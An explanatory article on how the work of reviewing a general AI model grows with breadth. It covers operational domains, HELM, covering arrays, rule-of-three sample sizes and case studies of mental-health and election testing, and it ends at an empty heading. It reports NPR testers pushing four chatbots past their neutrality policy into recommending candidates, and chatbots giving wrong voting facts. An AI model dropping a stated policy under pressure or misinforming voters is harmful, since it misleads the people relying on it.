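# How the work of reviewing an AI model grows with the range of things it can do

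## What does reviewing a general AI model involve?

A general AI model is one that people use for many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, explaining a blood test, translating a letter or correcting a computer program. Reviewing it means gathering evidence about what it can do and how it behaves, so that a developer, regulator or buyer can decide what to trust it with. Reviewers write test questions, grade answers, try to provoke harmful responses and watch the model in use. Much of this work requires people, often specialists. Developers keep adding subjects, languages, media and tools, and each addition may bring behaviors that someone has to check. People disagree about whether the human effort of checking has to grow in proportion.

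Review is easier to picture for a narrow system. IDx-DR is software that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. It analyzes pictures from one model of camera and recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in twelve months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). To test it, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They locked the software and set the pass marks before the trial began. The software had to catch more than 85% of the patients with more than mild disease and clear more than 82.5% of the rest. It caught 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized it.

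Even for this one task, accuracy depended on the setting. A nearly identical version had caught 97% of cases on a laboratory set of images, and Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to a stricter standard of comparison and partly to photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours of training. The software also did not flag 6 of the 11 patients whose optic discs had an enlarged cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. This did not count against it, because the FDA's terms of use warn that IDx-DR is not meant to detect any other disease. A general model has no such limit. A user can show it the same photograph and ask about glaucoma, or about driving home with dilated pupils, in any of dozens of languages, and it will usually answer.

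*Breadth* is the number of subject areas, languages, media, tools and task types that a model handles, regardless of how well it performs. A *cell* is one combination of conditions to check, such as medical advice in Swahili, and *coverage* is the share of cells for which reviewers have reliable evidence. IDx-DR has few cells, and the trial tested most of them. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity or test site on the share of cases caught. Nobody can list every cell for a general model, so reviewers must use judgment even to estimate the total number of cells when calculating coverage.

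Within a cell, reviewers want to know about the model's *competence*, meaning what it can do, and its *conduct*, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities, such as being honest, refusing harmful requests or cheating on a task. A model that can recognize the warning signs of a heart attack has the competence to send a patient to hospital, but it may still offer false comfort. *Transfer* is the degree to which a result in checked cells holds in unchecked ones. Most of the dispute over how much work review takes is about transfer, and competence and conduct may not transfer equally well.

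### Stating where a system should work

Engineers usually keep review finite by stating the conditions under which a system should work, called its *operational domain* (*operational design domain* in the car industry), and testing within them. Under guidance from the University of York, a developer should show that a self-driving vehicle operates safely in those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human driver. A developer who cannot show this may have to narrow the conditions.

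Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis, told California's regulator in August that its cars' domain, the conditions they are designed to drive in, includes every type of road, every speed limit and all rain and fog, but not widespread snow or ice. According to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*, Denver gets about 56 inches of snow a year, against under five in the coldest of the company's earlier cities. Anyone who had read the description of the domain could see that snow was the new condition. Under ISO's *Road Vehicles*, an international standard for writing these descriptions, a car that can drive itself everywhere has an unlimited domain, and the standard applies mainly to cars with limited ones.

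General models resemble the unlimited car. Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) argues that most audits of algorithms examine general properties of a system without asking where people will use it. Khlaaf thinks the risks of general models are intractable to evaluate because, without a defined operational domain, the models have too many applications. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose.

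Khlaaf's remedy is a separate risk assessment for each intended use. An assessor picks an application area from a list of 17, such as law, finance or human health, then considers the users, the parts of the system, the groups of people at risk and the assets at stake, and looks for hazards that arise from combinations of these. On this view, one assessment cannot cover several areas because the same risk can have different sources and consequences in each. This keeps each review finite, but the number of reviews grows with the number of uses.

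Reviewing a model only for a chosen use suits a company that builds a single-purpose product on top of a general model. The FDA is considering a similar approach for medical devices. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy, but Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency is thinking of evaluating the finished device and not the underlying model on its own. This approach is less suitable for a developer who releases a chatbot to the public without choosing a use for it.

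Users may also go beyond a product's stated purpose. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game whose makers had adapted the language model GPT-3 for it. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The game had an official operational domain but evidently no reliable way to detect when a player had left it.

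Ganguli and colleagues also argue that a model open to any input can have whole areas of ability that stay unknown, even to its makers, until some input happens to reveal them. An ability can also appear abruptly just because a model is made larger. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time; at 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had no warning. To show that an unplanned ability can be harmful, they had language models predict from short descriptions which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task for which they think no language model should be used. The difficulty remains even though the models of 2022 are long out of date, because a more capable model has more abilities for a reviewer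 to overlook.

### Choosing what to test

Reviewers who cannot list every use of a model can still say explicitly what they leave out. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, aimed to do this. It described each scenario, meaning a use someone might make of a model, by its task, domain and language. "Domain" here means the text's genre, its period, and the people who wrote it or whom it concerns. One example is answering questions, in English, about doctors' present-day clinical notes. Another is detecting toxic language in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

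Nobody could fill in the whole grid. The world has more than 6,000 languages, and Liang and colleagues concede that people will not think of some tasks until they see the technology that suggests them. They therefore kept mainly the tasks that ordinary users would meet, covered only English, though in several varieties, and tried to cover tasks, domains and languages independently rather than in combination. They admit that this risks missing important interactions, such as how well a model detects toxic language in text by marginalized groups. A plan of this kind can miss an *interaction failure*, which appears only when two or more conditions occur together.

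Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM) narrowed its selection to 42 scenarios. In the 16 core scenarios, it aimed to score every model on seven qualities, including accuracy, fairness and toxicity, and it covered 98 of the 112 possible pairs of scenario and quality. Testing 30 models took 4,939 runs and about 17 million queries, with $38,001 in fees for the commercial models and about 19,500 hours of graphics-processor time for the open ones. HELM raised the share of core scenarios on which the average model had results from 17.9% to 96%.

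Those are modest sums for a paper with fifty authors, and running the tests was the cheap part. Liang and colleagues attribute the gaps in their coverage to the availability of datasets and the effort of implementing scenarios, as well as computing power. The 96% also covers only 16 scenarios that they picked themselves, a very small part of the grid. *VHELM* (2024) later extended the scheme to images, with scenarios such as questions about medical pictures, while the experiments in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) use a ten-scenario version because it needs less computing.

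A year before HELM, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no such list could measure generality. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Grover walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then opens a door labeled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues hold that a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, is always specific, finite and tied to a context, and that adding more tests does not change this.

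Raji and colleagues draw their evidence from two benchmarks that researchers had treated as measures of general ability. The creators of GLUE, a test of language understanding, informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and chose among them mainly on practical grounds such as licensing. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, drew 45% of its images from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues also repeat the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's complaint about averages, which is that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom would want at least 99%. The standard of evidence therefore differs from task to task, and a single average hides the difference.

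This criticism applies directly to anyone who reads a high score as proof of general ability. It applies less to HELM, whose makers publish a list of what is missing, and it does not rule out learning about unchecked cells from a well-chosen sample. Raji and colleagues object partly to benchmark makers picking tasks for convenience, with no theory of the abilities behind them, which suggests that a better-founded choice could tell reviewers more. They also write that knowledge of a language is fairly self-contained and reusable across kinds of text, whereas knowledge of the world is open-ended. If so, transfer is probably strong for some abilities and weak for others, and someone has to measure how well each one transfers.

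### The argument from breadth to cost

The case for expecting review to become steadily more expensive has three premises:

1. New breadth brings new behaviors that matter.
2. Results elsewhere do not settle what those behaviors will be like.
3. Checking them takes human effort.

If all three premises hold, the human work of review grows with breadth, and how fast depends on how the number of cells grows. This conclusion depends heavily on the words "that matter" in the first premise. Teaching a chatbot to write limericks adds little review work compared with giving it access to a bank account.

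The transfer reply is an objection to the second premise. Patients already rely on something like transfer when they trust a doctor. In its discussion paper, the FDA grants that a generative device's range of inputs and outputs may be too large for representative testing to be practical, and it suggests a "competency-based" evaluation modeled on how clinicians earn their credentials. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, the agency reasons that examiners don't test clinicians on every scenario either. The proposed tests have ten elements, some concerning competence, such as adjusting a dose to a patient's weight, and others concerning conduct, such as staying within the device's scope when a user pushes against it (the AI Dungeon problem).

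Waymo (2025) makes a comparable claim about driving. It says it checks its cars in each new city against a proven baseline, and that fewer local peculiarities need work with every city. The company is describing its own product, but this is the pattern one would expect if transfer were strong, with each addition needing less work than the one before. The comparison with doctors is weaker, because examiners have generations of experience of how people who pass medical exams go on to perform, and transfer in people is not evidence of transfer in models.

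The automation reply weakens the third premise, because the human effort per cell falls if software writes the test cases and a second model grades the answers. Innolitics, which sells regulatory services and has lobbied for this approach since 2024, gives a rough example: people annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, and a model trained on their work does the judging after that. The FDA contemplates using a language model as the grader, provided it is independent of both the device's sponsor and the model's developer. But people still have to check the grader, and one that does well in English may do badly in Swahili, so the automation reply also depends on transfer.

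Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reported that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This would postpone some of the checking until after patients are exposed to the device, but would not by itself reduce the total amount of checking.

Missed faults matter more when AI systems help to build their successors. A fault in one model can enter the next through the code the first one writes, the training examples it produces or the tests it grades, and the people reviewing the new model may be relying on tools with the same fault. Rapid development makes this worse. Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that predictable gains from larger models drive such development by making investment much less risky, while each model's particular abilities remain hard to foresee. If a full review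 takes a team three months and a new model arrives every two, the team falls behind, and it falls behind faster if each model is broader than the last, unless results from the old model reduce the work on the new one.

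## How fast does the number of cases to check grow?

How quickly a review team falls behind depends on what it counts as a case. Suppose a model handles 20 subject areas, 30 languages and 4 media (text, images, speech and video) and can use 10 tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, each of which is on or off. A condition is any one of these settings, such as medicine, Swahili or having the browser switched on. A real product may have more of each, but these numbers are large enough to show how much the number of cases depends on the rule for combining conditions.

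### Counting conditions, combinations and pairs

The least demanding rule is to check every condition once, changing one thing at a time and leaving the rest at an ordinary setting, such as English text with no tools. That takes 20 + 30 + 4 + 10 = 64 tests. A 31st language adds one test, and so does an 11th tool. HELM came close to this approach. No test combines medicine with Swahili, so failures that appear only in such combinations go unnoticed.

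At the other extreme, a team checks every combination, for a total of 20 × 30 × 4 × 2¹⁰ = 2,457,600. (Ten tools, each on or off, have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible settings.) A 31st language adds 81,920 combinations, one for each mix of subject, medium and tool settings. An 11th tool doubles the total. With 25 tools, the total would pass 80 billion.

Software testers use a compromise called a *covering array*. In this case the model has 13 factors (subject, language, medium and the ten tools), each with its own list of values. A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that includes, for any t factors, every combination of their values at least once. At strength 2, the tests include every pair of values, such as medicine with Swahili, Swahili with the browser on, or speech with the calendar off. This saves work because each test covers many pairs at once. A medical question in Swahili, with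 a photograph attached and the browser on, fixes a value for all 13 factors and so covers 78 pairs.

Covering every pair takes at least as many tests as the product of the two largest factors. In the example, every subject has to be tested with every language, and each test has room for only one of each, so the minimum is 20 × 30 = 600 tests. Here 600 are also enough. Each language appears in 20 tests and each subject in 30, so a tester can rotate through the four media, toss a coin for each tool in each test, and almost certainly cover all the remaining pairs. A 31st language adds 20 tests, one for each subject. An 11th tool doesn't raise the minimum, because it only adds a coin toss to each existing test, and the same 600 tests would have room for a hundred tools.

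*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the number of tests needed to cover every combination of values for any t of n factors. If each factor has v values, that number grows in proportion to vᵗ log n. A random test contains any particular combination of t values with probability 1/vᵗ, so the chance that N random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N rises. The number of combinations to cover grows only as a power of n, so N needs to grow only in proportion to log n. In the guide's examples, 13 tests cover every combination of settings for any three of 10 on/off switches, and 33 tests do the same for 34 switches, which have about 17 billion possible settings in all.

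Raising t increases the number of tests much more, because each step multiplies it by roughly v. When the factors have different sizes, as they do here, the minimum number of tests at strength t is the product of the sizes of the t largest factors.

| What the team checks | Tests | A 31st language adds | An 11th tool adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition once | 64 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pair (minimum) | 600 | 20 | 0 |
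| Every set of three (minimum) | 2,400 | 80 | 0 |
| Every set of six (minimum) | 19,200 | 640 | 0 |
| Every combination | 2,457,600 | 81,920 | 2,457,600 |

Actual arrays can be somewhat larger than the minimum. Kuhn and colleagues describe an application that has to run on 72 possible computer setups. The minimum at strength 2 is nine tests, and their array has ten.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

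To choose t, a tester has to guess how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, tried to estimate this number from data. They went through 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven fails only at high power with the timer at 20 minutes, the count is two. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide added network security software. The table gives the share of failures that needed no more than a given number of conditions.

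| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Web server | NASA system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | | 99% | 96% | | 100% |
| 6 | | 100% | 100% | | |

No failure needed more than six conditions. Some famous ones needed only one, such as the Ariane 5 rocket disaster, which required only a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. If no failure ever needed more than six, testing every set of six conditions would reveal as much as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but warns that it does not guarantee finding every defect. In the running example, the minimum would be 19,200 tests, less than 1% of the full 2.46 million. Testing only pairs would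 take even fewer tests, but it would have missed 38% of the network security failures.

The table makes the ceiling look firmer than it is. It includes only failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed, and only 109 of the 342 medical recalls came with enough detail to count the conditions involved. A failure that needs eight conditions would seldom occur and would be hard to reproduce, so it may well be missing from the data. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also restrict their argument to software whose variables have few distinct values and whose behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events, so it does not cover long conversations with a chatbot.

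One explanation in the 2010 guide for the low counts is that programmers write few branches that depend on many variables at once. Among 7,685 branching expressions in aircraft software, 74% involved a single variable and 94% involved one or two. A neural network has no such branches and computes its answer by passing the whole input through millions or billions of parameters. This reason for expecting a low t therefore does not apply, and reviewers have to look at how neural networks actually fail.

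### Do neural networks fail in the same way?

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Wan and Wang gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures, and damaged the picture, the question or both. They used five kinds of damage for pictures, such as blur, and five for questions, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This makes 20 damaged versions of each picture, 20 of each question and 400 combinations of the two. They ran all of them, so they could work out afterwards what any shorter set of tests would have missed.

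Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, answered some questions correctly under all 40 kinds of single damage but got 29% and 26% of those questions wrong under at least one combination. One Qwen model correctly answered "black" when either the picture was slightly blurred or a few characters of the question were garbled, but answered "brown" with both changes. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed, so the problem would barely show in an average. Chance explains few of the failures, since about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang reran the tests.

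They then tried covering arrays. With four factors (the kind and strength of damage to the picture, and the same for the question), 25 tests cover every pair of settings. These arrays found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 43% and 44% for 25 combinations picked at random. Testing the strongest damage first found 65% and 68%. The models were small, at 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger ones might break less often, but their remaining failures may not be easier to find.

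The experiment also shows that the NIST counts are ambiguous, because the number of conditions required to trigger a failure depends partly on how the failure is described. If a damaged picture is one condition and a damaged question is another, each of these failures requires only two conditions, but covering all pairs takes the full 400 tests. If kind and strength of damage are separate factors, covering all pairs takes only 25 tests, but the same failure may require four conditions. The 20 subjects and 30 languages also depend on how they are described. A reviewer who treats Swahili as a single value assumes that results for one variety of Swahili transfer to others within the same cell. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo make the equivalent assumption when they sort a continuous variable into classes and let one value represent each class.

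Average performance is easier to predict. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) predicted the accuracy of image and text classifiers under three or four simultaneous kinds of damage, using only tests with one or two. Their estimates for groups of tests were off by less than 7%. This is compatible with what Wan and Wang found, because accuracy over thousands of inputs can fall in a regular way as damage accumulates even when the particular questions that flip depend on particular combinations. A low t can be enough for a reviewer who wants to know how well a model does overall, but not for one who wants to know whether it will ever give a certain kind of patient the wrong dose.

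Research on the inner workings of networks gives mixed evidence. The evidence is also indirect, because it measures influence on the output rather than failures. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) masked parts of an input to see which words or image patches acted together. In two of their tasks, about 200 interactions were enough to describe a model's behavior on a given input. When a large group of words mattered, smaller groups inside it usually mattered too, so a tester who checks pairs might get some warning of trouble with triples. But the interactions are specific to each input. In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how strongly two parts of an input affect each other as more of the surrounding input is present. The effect was strong with very little context, weak with a moderate amount, and strong with nearly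 all of it, unlike the steady decline in the NIST table.

Researchers have also disputed whether coverage predicts a neural network's mistakes. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) reports a correlation between coverage and test error that critics had denied, but the evidence comes from a single dataset of handwritten digits. Testers may have no better measure, since NIST points out that the usual measures of how much of a program's code the tests exercise do not apply to many AI components. Covering every pair is still worth doing as a minimum, because it catches failures that 64 separate checks would miss. But there is no good reason to treat a pass as nearly exhaustive, even though the NIST data might justify doing so for a web server.

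### How many trials does each cell need?

A covering array lists which combinations to test, but not how many times to test each one. Ordinary programs usually do the same thing every time they get the same input, so one test per combination may be enough. But a combination such as medical advice in Swahili includes many different questions, and a language model may answer the same question differently each time, so one good answer is weak evidence that the others will be good.

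The *rule of three* gives the number of trials. Suppose the model fails on a share p of the questions in a cell. The chance that it gets through n independent questions without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, because at any higher failure rate a clean run would be rarer still:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This approximation works for n above about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, who may think an operation is safe because they have not yet seen it go badly wrong.

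To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a reviewer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the reviewer needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure, to make the same claim. The trials must also be independent and resemble real use, so 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions would show almost nothing.

Those 3,000 trials establish only an average failure rate, which can hide a much higher rate in one area. Suppose people use all 600 pairs of subject and language equally often. The model might never fail in 599 of them but fail 60% of the time in the last, such as questions about medicines in one language. Its average failure rate would be 0.6/600, or 1 in 1,000. People asking about medicines in that language would get bad answers more often than good ones, despite the model's excellent overall score.

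If the reviewers spread their 3,000 trials evenly, with five in each cell, they would very probably notice a cell that fails 60% of the time, since it has only about a 1% chance of giving five good answers in a row. They would be much more likely to miss a cell that fails 20% of the time, which would pass all five trials about a third of the time. Five good answers rule out only failure rates above 45%. If the reviewers drew their questions from actual use instead, a rare language might not come up. A cell that accounts for 1 in 100,000 requests has about a 3% chance of appearing even once in 3,000 draws.

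Showing that every cell is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials in each of the 600 cells, or 1.8 million in total. This is still a little lenient, because the 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. About 5% of cells right at the limit will pass by luck, which could mean 30 of the 600. To be 95% sure that no cell above the limit has passed, a team would need about 9,400 clean trials per cell, or 5.6 million in total.

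These limits can also lead to estimates that are too pessimistic. Averaging the five-trial limit of 45% across all the cells would suggest that the model might fail 45% of the time overall, when the same 3,000 clean trials put the average failure rate below 0.1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three compounds their pessimism. Some statisticians would also object that the rule leaves out everything known before the first trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information in the estimate. A reviewer who has watched a model do well in 29 languages knows something about the 30th. How much depends on how well performance transfers between languages, which has to be found by testing rather than from the formula.

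Testing for very rare failures takes an impractical number of trials, even without dividing the cases into cells. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing cannot establish the failure rates that life-critical software requires. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on ten thousand machines. Butler and Finelli concluded that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the decline in failures as programmers fix faults, do not solve this problem. They concluded the same about fault-tolerant software, in which several teams write separate versions of a program so that one can cover for another, on the assumption that the versions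 fail independently.

Few people expect a chatbot to meet that target, and most of its mistakes do not kill anyone, but the limit still matters for rare and serious conduct, such as helping someone build a weapon or sabotaging a user's work. To show by testing alone that this happens less than once in 10 million requests, a developer needs 30 million clean trials, drawn from requests like those the model will actually receive. With fewer trials, the claim would have to rest partly on other grounds, such as an understanding of why the model behaves as it does or safeguards outside the model.

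### What this costs in reviewer hours

A computer can easily run a million trials, but it is harder to tell whether the outputs are right, which testers call the oracle problem. Kuhn and colleagues remark in their 2010 guide that a thousand test inputs are of little help if nobody can determine what the output should have been. For ordinary software, a tester can watch for crashes, build checks into the code or compare the output with a formal specification. Good medical advice in Swahili has no formal specification, so a doctor who speaks Swahili, or an automated grader that such a doctor has checked, has to judge the answers.

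Suppose people do all the judging, each response takes five minutes, and a reviewer works 1,600 hours a year. Five minutes is more than enough for a limerick, but a long contract would take far longer. Reviewing one response for each of the 64 conditions takes about 5 hours, and reviewing one for each of the 600 pairs takes 50. Covering every set of six takes at least 1,600 hours, or a year's work for one person. Reviewing one response for every combination would take one person 128 years.

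Repeating trials adds more work than the covering array removed. The 3,000 trials for the average take 250 hours, which a small team could finish in a couple of weeks. The 1.8 million trials for all 600 cells take 150,000 hours, or about 94 years of one person's work. If a new model arrived every two months and the team repeated every trial each time, it would need more than 560 reviewers, many of them with a rare combination of specialty and language. A 31st language would add 20 cells and 5,000 hours.

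These totals depend heavily on holding every cell to the same standard, which few reviewers would do. Suppose that only 30 of the 600 cells are dangerous enough to need a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. If a limit of 1 in 10 is acceptable in the other 570, 30 clean trials are enough in each. The total then falls from 1.8 million trials to 107,100, and the work from 94 years to between five and six. A 31st language would add 20 cells and, if one of them is dangerous, about 300 hours of judging.

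## What does a new subject area or language add to review?

The totals in the previous section count all subjects equally. A 21st subject adds 30 cells, one for each language, whether the subject is gardening or suicide. In practice, the amount of work added varies much more, partly because judging answers is only some of it. For a new subject, experts must first decide what a good answer looks like. For a new language, someone has to check that the old questions still make sense.

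### Conversations about mental health

OpenAI already tested how its models respond to talk of suicide and self-harm when it announced, in October 2025, that it would add two subjects to the standard safety tests for its future models. One is emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to a chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. The other is mental health emergencies that do not involve suicide, such as psychosis and mania.

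Wider use of ChatGPT, rather than a new ability to talk about feelings, helped make emotional distress a subject for review. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that such distress exists in every society, so as more people use a chatbot, some of their conversations will involve it. Failures in use, and perhaps public pressure over them, also played a part. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already acknowledged that the company's systems sometimes did not behave as intended in sensitive situations.

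Some tests become necessary because models grow more capable. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is of little use until the model knows enough to help. Emotional reliance depends more on what people do with a product they already have, so examining the model before release gives less warning. OpenAI's better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, for example, came after GPT-5's release. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to OpenAI's published report on the model's testing, the company had noted at launch that it was still working on them.

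To build them, OpenAI first mapped out the possible harms and wrote detailed guides describing such conversations and the desirable responses. It asked outside experts to check these definitions, changed the model and measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care clinicians helped by writing ideal responses, analyzing and rating the models' responses, and giving general advice.

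The psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 responses from newer and older models. At the five minutes per response assumed in the previous section, reading them would take about 150 hours, or less than an hour for each of the 170 clinicians. Five minutes may be too little for a conversation with someone who is delusional, and some responses needed more than one reader. Even so, much of the effort probably went into deciding what to look for. That work is largely done once, because OpenAI can run the finished tests on later models, as it can with HealthBench, its earlier set of health tests.

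Ordinary use would have supplied very few test cases. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 1,000 such messages would take about 10 million. OpenAI therefore built sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, chosen because they were likely to provoke a bad response. It warns that error rates on these sets do not represent average use. Reviewers can use the sets to check whether a model has improved, but not to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, which is the kind of rate the rule of three puts an upper limit on.

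The table shows how often two versions of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted, according to its automated graders.

| Area | August 2025 version | October 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

The August version did best in the one area that OpenAI had long tested. If good conduct transferred easily between neighboring subjects, a model that usually responded well to a suicidal user should also have done fairly well with a delusional one. The comparison is rough because the three sets may not be equally hard. Scores in some older categories also rose between the two versions. OpenAI's addendum, for example, lists increases from 65% to 71% for threatening harassment and from 78% to 83% for violent wrongdoing. These gains could be transfer from the mental health work or the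 result of other changes in the same update.

Clinicians who rated the same responses agreed on whether they were desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and more trials cannot fix this disagreement. A claim that fewer than 1 response in 1,000 is bad means little if about a quarter of the verdicts depend on which expert gives them, although the disagreements may be mostly about borderline cases.

Some of the work may be reusable in other subjects. OpenAI has since worked on recognizing risks of self-harm and harm to others that become clear only over time, and it has said it may explore similar methods for biology and computer security. Specialists in those fields would still have to define what counts as a dangerous conversation.

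### Questions about voting

Most questions about how to vote have a definite right answer, but the answer depends on where the voter lives. States United's *AI and Elections* notes that registration deadlines, mail ballot procedures and polling places vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and change with every election cycle. A reviewer who counts voting as one subject out of 20 is therefore counting thousands of different cases as one. The reviewer's results also go out of date, because a change in the law can make a correct answer wrong even if the model stays the same.

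*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives an idea of the labor involved. The researchers prepared 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states and used official sources to write a full answer to each, including deadlines, exceptions and possible changes in the law. That required 150 reference answers, and covering all 50 states would require 750. They put the questions to six models in English and Spanish, which produced 1,800 responses. A language model looked for possible errors, and then seven analysts coded the responses by hand. The analysts also rechecked a sample of 300 to see whether their coding was consistent.

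In English, 71% of the responses were accurate and complete, 16% were correct at the core but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Two responses from Meta's Muse Spark gave the wrong date for Election Day. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was accurate and complete 89% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, while the other four models scored between 61% and 66%. The test was harder than average because de la Fuente and colleagues deliberately chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies. They asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

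The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test, which found the same kind of variation. It analyzed 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 close races in the 2026 midterm elections, using questions that people commonly type into Google. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics in an October sample were inaccurate or outdated. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

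Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers about voting, Microsoft's Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. A good result for one chatbot is therefore weak evidence about another, and a buyer choosing among seven products needs close to seven tests. But the reference answers only need to be written once, so testing each extra product takes less work than testing the first.

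Reviewers like to test models through interfaces built for software developers, because a program can send thousands of questions through them, but the public uses the apps and websites, where the same product may behave differently. McQue (2026) covered the study for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to a summary of that story, Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the study used a developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the web and found them similar. De la Fuente and colleagues used developer interfaces for five of their six models and mention the same limitation.

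NPR's reporters also ran a small test of their own. All five chatbots they tried declined at first to recommend candidates, but after two or three prompts four of them produced lists that matched the supposed voter's opinions. An election reviewer therefore has to check not only whether a chatbot knows the deadlines but also whether it keeps to its own policy of neutrality, which a set of reference answers can't test.

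Local facts are at least easier to score than responses to people in distress. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post asked six chatbots for ballot guides for addresses in every US county and analyzed more than 3,000 of them. The chatbots failed 48% of the time to say which congressional district an address was in. Where an official list of districts or candidates exists, software can do much of this checking, so thousands of cells need not require thousands of expert judgments. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but their chatbots still made significant errors. ChatGPT, for instance, included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist.

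In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a 2024 test by Proof News, most of the testers rated about half of the answers inaccurate. One model produced the false claim that Californians could vote by text message. The later figures are much better, although the questions and standards were different. Reviewers still need to cover voting after two years of progress, and the improvement doesn't show how accurately a particular chatbot answers questions about the rules in a particular county.

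### The same questions in another language

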